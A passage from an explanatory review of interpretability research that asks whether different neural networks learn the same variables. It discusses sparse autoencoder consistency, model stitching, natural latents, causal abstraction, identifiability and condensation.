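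Shi and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce such differences. They repeatedly trained a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs they compared at each sample size met their standard for agreement on distances or neighbours. With the penalty, the runs agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples.

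This problem may be milder in realistic networks. In networks trained on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without the penalty, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Still, two networks with a low similarity score may have the same concepts, and two with a high score may use different variables.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

A better test of shared variables would compare individual features. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work on "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns in several vision models. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find features in language models, but which features they find depends partly on the autoencoder.

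In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, varying only the random starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30 percent of them. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

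When two autoencoders find different features in the same network, comparisons between networks are hard to interpret, because differences between their autoencoders may not reflect any difference between the networks. Retraining the autoencoder also doesn't test whether the language model would learn the same features if it were trained again.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) avoids part of this problem by training a single autoencoder on the activations of four language models, which adapters first translate into a common space. For any two of the models, about 24 of the 32 features active on a given input were the same. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, a model whose activations were not used to train the autoencoder. One feature responded to numbers in the different models, and another to various nationalities.

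These results show that a single list of features can describe several models quite well. But some of the agreement may come from the adapters, which had already aligned the models' activations. The experiment also compares only when features are active, not how the models use them.

### Translating between networks

Two networks can store the same information along different axes. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) addresses this with relative representations, which replace an input's coordinates with its similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, or anchors.

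Suppose one network represents "cat" as (1, 0), "car" as (0, 1) and "dog" as (0.8, 0.6). A second network has the same representations rotated by 90 degrees, so "cat" is (0, 1), "car" is (−1, 0) and "dog" is (−0.6, 0.8). The coordinates of "dog" differ, but in both networks its similarity is 0.8 to "cat" and 0.6 to "car". A component that takes these similarities as input can therefore work with either network. Moschella reports that independently trained networks can often exchange representations without retraining, either through such similarities or by translating directly between their activation spaces.

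Researchers have also joined networks directly through model stitching. They run the early layers of one network, convert the activations with a simple learned map, and feed the result into the later layers of another. Huh and colleagues describe several successes, including a vision model and a language model that could caption images and answer questions about them when connected by only a linear map.

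Stitching gives better evidence about use than a similarity score does, because the second network has to process the translated activations. But researchers usually train the map to produce good answers, so it could join two unrelated directions, as parasite features do. Good performance therefore shows that the first network has the necessary information and that the second can be steered with it, but not that the two networks represent it with the same variables.

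Translation without any matched examples would be more impressive, because the map could rely only on the overall shape of the two spaces. Koepke and colleagues say such methods exist but have worked only in restricted settings. For example, one experiment matched images to words using datasets with just 100 categories.

### Do networks agree with people?

Huh and colleagues also review evidence that artificial networks resemble brains. The better vision networks do on tasks such as recognising objects, the better they tend to predict activity in the visual system. Networks' measures of image similarity often match human judgements, even without training to imitate them.

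Colour is a clear example. Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours, and that larger models do so more closely. Huh and colleagues got roughly the same arrangement from a very different source, images alone, by counting how often colours appear near each other. However, people who see colours wrote the text, and engineers design cameras to suit human eyes, so the agreement may reflect human vision as well as the world.

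*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a more general prediction. If brains and networks approach the same representation of reality, then whatever makes networks more alike, such as greater size or training on both text and images, should also make them more like brains. Confirming this prediction would not rule out other explanations. Language models learn from human writing, so a better model of the text may resemble human brains because humans produced that text. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers also introduce bias by often trying to build systems that behave like people.

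### A shared world or shared training?

The networks in these studies describe the same world, but they also have much else in common. Most of the language models are transformers trained on overlapping text from the internet. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that similarity scores depend on the inputs researchers use for the comparison as well as on the models.

The design of the networks also affects how similar their representations are. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models with random weights had more similar representations than trained ones. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input before the model selects an answer, and it was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. The paper attributes the remaining similarity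 to shared architecture and data, not to a common model of reality.

The random models score high without any learning, probably because even untrained networks tend to give similar activations to similar inputs. But trained networks may agree for a different reason, so the paper's conclusion is stronger than this comparison supports.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that networks may converge on the same statistical model of their observations without representing a single underlying reality. Convergence on a statistical model might be enough for Wentworth's hypothesis if the statistics come from the world. We can't tell from most current experiments whether they do, because the networks share so many other influences.

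None of these experiments measures whether a network's latents satisfy mediation and redundancy. The Shallow Review, a catalogue of AI safety research, lists eight outputs related to natural abstractions, and none of their titles suggests a direct test of these conditions. One of the eight is the original paper on the Platonic representation hypothesis, but its similarity scores can't replace such a test. Suppose two networks group photographs by a small logo in one corner. They could agree perfectly about which photographs are neighbours, but the logo would not be a natural latent of the image patches, because we can't infer it from a patch on the other side of the picture.

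## What could fix the right variables before a match is tested?

Similar representations do not show which variables a network uses, and causal tests can only be run on variables that researchers propose. More testing does not remove this limit. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with a list of candidate descriptions of a network. They repeatedly choose an intervention for which the remaining candidates make different predictions, then discard those that predict the wrong result. When no allowed intervention can separate the remaining candidates, they all predict the network's responses correctly, as long as the true description was on the list.

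The method was tested on networks that read handwritten digits in coloured ink and could rely on either shape or colour. Certifying what a network detected took an average of 13.6 edits per image. But some networks bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and the method could then issue a worthless certificate without warning. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69 percent of these cases.

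The candidate variables therefore have to come from somewhere else. Under several theories, we would choose them from the structure of the data before looking at how the network uses them.

### Recovering the factors behind the data

Researchers in causal representation learning assume that hidden factors generated the data, and ask when a learner is guaranteed to recover them. The factors are identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly has the same factors, apart from harmless differences such as order or scale. Identifiability usually requires extra assumptions. Alice and Bob, for instance, fitted the data from the two sensors equally well with different latents.

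One useful assumption is that the data are diverse. If wings and beaks always appear together, nobody can learn from pictures alone that they are separate concepts. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove that hidden concepts are identifiable if the classes in the data are diverse enough. The proof doesn't assume a particular type of concept or a particular way that concepts produce the data. If only some concepts meet the diversity condition, the theory can still offer guarantees for those.

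*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) has a related theorem for language models. It assumes that hidden concepts generate both the context and the next word, that the possible next words are diverse enough, and that the context almost determines the concepts. Under these assumptions, the model's activations are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts given the context. This would help explain why linear methods often work, but researchers still need another way to separate the mixed concepts.

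A concept may also need several coordinates. An object's position on a table takes two numbers, which one network might encode along the table's edges and another along the diagonals. With block identifiability, a learner recovers each group of coordinates as a whole, but the coordinates within a group can differ between learners. Earlier theorems guarantee this in certain settings, for example when the observation is a sum of separate contributions, one from each group.

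Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, connect this to constructive abstraction. They start with a representation that is already divided into blocks, one for each high-level variable, and re-express it with an invertible map T. They prove that two statements are equivalent:

- Every constructive abstraction built on the original blocks is still constructive after the change.
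- T only changes coordinates within each block, and then at most reorders the coordinates.

Block identifiability allows only changes of this kind. So if two learners recover the same blocks, a high-level model built on one learner's blocks also applies to the other's, provided that researchers track which coordinates belong to which concept.

The guarantee fails when T mixes blocks. Suppose two blocks hold one bit each, x₁ and x₂, and we replace them with y₁, which is 1 if the two bits differ, and y₂ = x₂. To fix x₁ at 0 in the new coordinates, we have to copy y₂ into y₁ rather than set y₁ to a constant. We also need both y₁ and y₂ to work out x₁, and y₂ to work out x₂, so the two concepts no longer have separate groups. The translation is still an exact transformation, but the abstraction is not constructive. The circuit with D₁ and D₂ differed from the pair-by-pair algorithm in the same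 way. Some maps that mix blocks preserve a particular abstraction because the mixed-in part cancels out, but each of them breaks at least one other abstraction.

The theorem also assumes that both causal models are deterministic and that interventions set whole blocks. Because it assumes that researchers already have the blocks and an exact abstraction, it protects a correct choice of variables but does not help them find one.

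Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small autoencoders trained on artificial data. Each autoencoder had two blocks, and its design matched the process that generated the data. They changed a concept in one autoencoder, translated the edit into the coordinates of four others, and compared the results with what the true process would have produced. The error never exceeded 1.2 percent of the variance in the data, compared with about 0.8 percent when the autoencoders only reconstructed their inputs. But six of the ten additional autoencoders reconstructed the data too poorly to be used, and the researchers needed labelled examples to identify which block held each concept. They left tests on real networks to future work.

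### Looking for natural latents in activations

Another proposal is to search a network for activations that satisfy mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a biased die in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*. Alice thinks a series of numbers came from rolling the die. Bob is a neural network that predicts the numbers equally well, but its internals are disorganized. In Alice's model, the bias approximately mediates between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, and she can estimate it from either batch.

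The translation theorem then allows Alice to draw conclusions about Bob's activations:

- If some activations mediate between the batches, they must encode the bias, though they may contain other information too.
- If we can estimate some activations precisely from either batch alone, the bias determines them. They might record only how often the die lands on 1 or 2, for example.
- If the same activations meet both conditions, the activations and the bias determine each other, so the network has the human concept of the bias.

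This requires neither an algorithm nor interventions, an advantage over distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains on the output it is supposed to explain.

The mediation condition is sometimes easy to meet, as in a recurrent network, which reads one number at a time and updates an internal state. Its later predictions depend on earlier numbers only through that state, so the whole state after 100 rolls mediates between the batches in the network's own model. The state may contain irrelevant details, such as the last roll, but we can't estimate these from the next 100 rolls, so the redundancy condition excludes them. In a transformer, later positions can draw on information from all earlier ones, so we would have to consider together everything they read from those positions.

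The match would be approximate, because 100 rolls of a nearly fair die reveal the probability of each face only to within about four percentage points. The function from the activations to the bias could also be arbitrarily complicated, the same problem alignment maps have. The example is a thought experiment, and the post reports no measurements on a trained network. According to the post, everyday concepts such as cars and trees probably also involve several latents, each natural for different parts of the data.

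### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with many latents at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Each notebook at the desk has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag, and the aim is to keep the total amount of text fetched small. Information that several answers share should therefore go in one notebook with several tags, so that the clerk never fetches it twice.

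In the formal version, each latent has a scope, which is the set of observed variables it contributes to. The latents that contribute to an observed variable must together determine it. For any set Q of observed variables, the cost is

score(Q) = Σ H(latent | all latents with larger scopes that contain its own)

where the sum runs over every latent whose scope overlaps Q. The cost can't be lower than the entropy of the variables in Q. If it equals that entropy for every possible Q, the condensation is perfect.

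Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A coin flip chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic is one bit, and each word adds one more. The table shows the cost in bits of three ways to store this information:

| Question | Entropy | Words stored separately | Topic stored for all three words | Topic stored for words 2 and 3 only |
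|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the version that stores the topic for all three words is perfect. The others sometimes pay for the topic more than once.

Two perfect condensations of the same variables must largely agree. For any scope, the latents at that scope and above in each condensation determine those in the other. Gillen and Chiang (2026) show in *A summary of condensation* that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case. If a natural latent exists, we can store it once for all the observed variables and store each variable's remaining information separately. For example, the topic is a natural latent of the three words. But a condensation generally yields only a weaker kind of natural latent, and recovering it may require all but one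 of the observed variables.

Perfect condensations are rare because we must be able to work out each latent from any single variable in its scope. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat relaxes this requirement. He imagines many dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of two particular dice. One observation gives little information about either die's bias, but a large enough set of observations involving the same die reveals it. He outlines a theorem that two condensations of this looser kind have matching latents if the scopes within each are different enough. He is looking for less artificial examples. A picture of a tree may not work, because the latent for the tree's overall shape and the latent for one branch may overlap too much.

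Some data have no good condensation. Demski attributes this to negative interaction information, which roughly means that variables reveal more together than separately. The pair-by-pair algorithm has this property. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, its two verdicts and its answer each carry one bit, and any two of them are independent but together determine the third. Since no two share information, we have to store all three separately, which takes 3 bits even though they contain only 2 in total. Demski also points out that the theory ignores how much computation is needed.

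Kirchner tested the score, but not the agreement theorem, on small transformers and GPT-2 small. He took features from sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis (PCA) and random directions, and defined each feature's scope as the word positions it correlated with. On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86 percent of the best possible improvement over storing everything separately. On the openings of children's stories, it again did better than PCA, which did better than random directions.

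PCA scored best when the shared concept was the first word of a sequence, chosen from 50 words. The sparse autoencoder split this concept into features for individual words, each inactive on about 98 percent of inputs, while PCA used a few broad distinctions that covered all the words. So the score can show when a method splits one variable into many. Researchers could test whether good condensations agree in practice by comparing autoencoders trained from different random seeds. Kirchner suggests this comparison but did not run it.

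### Detailed and abstract variables in one model

Causal abstraction uses separate models for the network and the algorithm. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) want to put detailed and abstract variables in the same model, and show why an ordinary causal graph can't do this. Suppose a thermostat reacts to the average of several sensor readings, with some random noise. If we know the average, the individual readings don't help us predict the reaction any better. The average doesn't help either if we already know the readings, because we can calculate it from them. Any graph whose structure implied both facts would also imply that the reaction is independent of the readings and the average, which is false.

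A factored space model instead describes every possible outcome as a combination of independent factors. Every variable is a function of these factors, and its history is the set of factors it depends on. If the factors are two coin flips, the history of "the first coin is heads" contains only the first flip, while the history of "the coins match" contains both. If we learn that the coins match, the history of the first coin expands to include both flips, because each flip now determines the other.

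Garrabrant and colleagues use histories to define structural independence. They prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent for every choice of probabilities that keeps the factors independent. With two fair coins, the first flip is independent of whether the coins match, but the two variables are not structurally independent because they become dependent if the second coin is biased.

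The theory lets us state how an abstract variable relates to the details beneath it, but it does not select the variables. Any distribution has a trivial model with a single factor. Garrabrant and colleagues are interested in applying their ideas to interpretability but do not develop that application.

The Shallow Review also lists a talk by Fernando Rosas called "Identifying Abstractions" and a paper of his on the origin of hierarchical emergence. A central condition in his work on emergence is informational closure. A high-level process is closed if, once we know its past, the low-level details don't help us predict its future. For example, suppose a counter moves at random to a neighbouring corner of a hexagon, with corners numbered 0 to 5. A process that tracks only whether the corner is odd or even is closed, because it alternates at every move and knowing the exact corner adds nothing.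 A process that tracks only whether the counter is on corner 0 is not closed, because knowing how far the counter is from corner 0 helps predict when it will land there. Closure rules out some bad variables, but it can't single out one description, since a constant and the complete low-level state are both closed.

### What information misses, and what interventions miss

Natural latents are defined in terms of a probability distribution over the world, regardless of whether a network uses them. Causal abstraction tests whether a network uses a variable, but not whether other learners would share it. A variable can therefore meet one theory's criteria and fail the other's.

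In the equality network, for instance, the four inputs are independent if all sixteen combinations are equally likely, so the only natural latent is a constant. Yet interventions show that the network computes whether each pair matches. This information is useful for the task, but it does not summarise anything that different parts of the input share.

Conversely, a network may represent a natural latent without using it for a particular task. For example, a character's gender could be close to a natural latent of a story, because the pronouns in either half reveal it, but a network that represents it may not use it when choosing between "is" and "are".

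In Kirchner's small transformer, the two approaches describe the same variable differently. The topic concerns all three words if we judge by information, but only the second and third if we judge by use. Deleting the topic feature worsens the model's predictions for only those two words, because the model has to predict the first before it has seen any evidence of the topic. Linking the topic to only two words is the arrangement in the table above that sometimes counts the topic twice.

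Two results come closest to joining the two theories. Zaghw and colleagues connect identifiability to constructive abstraction, but do not use the natural latent conditions. Gillen and Chiang connect natural latents to condensation without considering interventions. Zaghw and colleagues also cite work by Li and others that uses observations from before and after unknown interventions to work out which latents we can't tell apart and have to merge. None of these results shows that a trained network will use natural latents as its causal variables.

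### What a combined criterion would require

A combined criterion would have to include at least the following:

1. The researchers say how they divide the data into parts, and show that the proposed variable approximately satisfies mediation and redundancy for those parts.
2. A simple function of the activations gives the variable's value, so that the function can't do the network's work for it.
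3. The researchers fix this function, and the way they will change the variable, before they look at the effect on the output.
4. Interchange interventions then have the effects that the algorithm predicts, including on new kinds of input.

The third requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because knowing how to read a variable does not determine how to change it. In the verb example, we could set the gender neuron to a given value and either change grammatical number too or leave it alone, and a parasite feature appears only if we change both. Similarly, Zaghw and colleagues found many settings of a block that gave the same value of a concept, and they picked the nearest one.

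We could avoid this problem if we identified all the relevant variables in a layer together instead of one at a time. If we also knew the direction for grammatical number, we could see that the parasite's swap changes number as well as gender. Block identifiability and condensation are promising because both aim to recover a whole set of variables.

The first requirement is too strict for some variables. It would rule out the verdicts in the equality network, and probably many other intermediate steps in a computation. It would be more reasonable to apply it only to variables that are meant to represent something in the world, such as the topic of a text or the bias of a die. Researchers would still have to propose what the network computes from these variables and test each proposed step by intervention.
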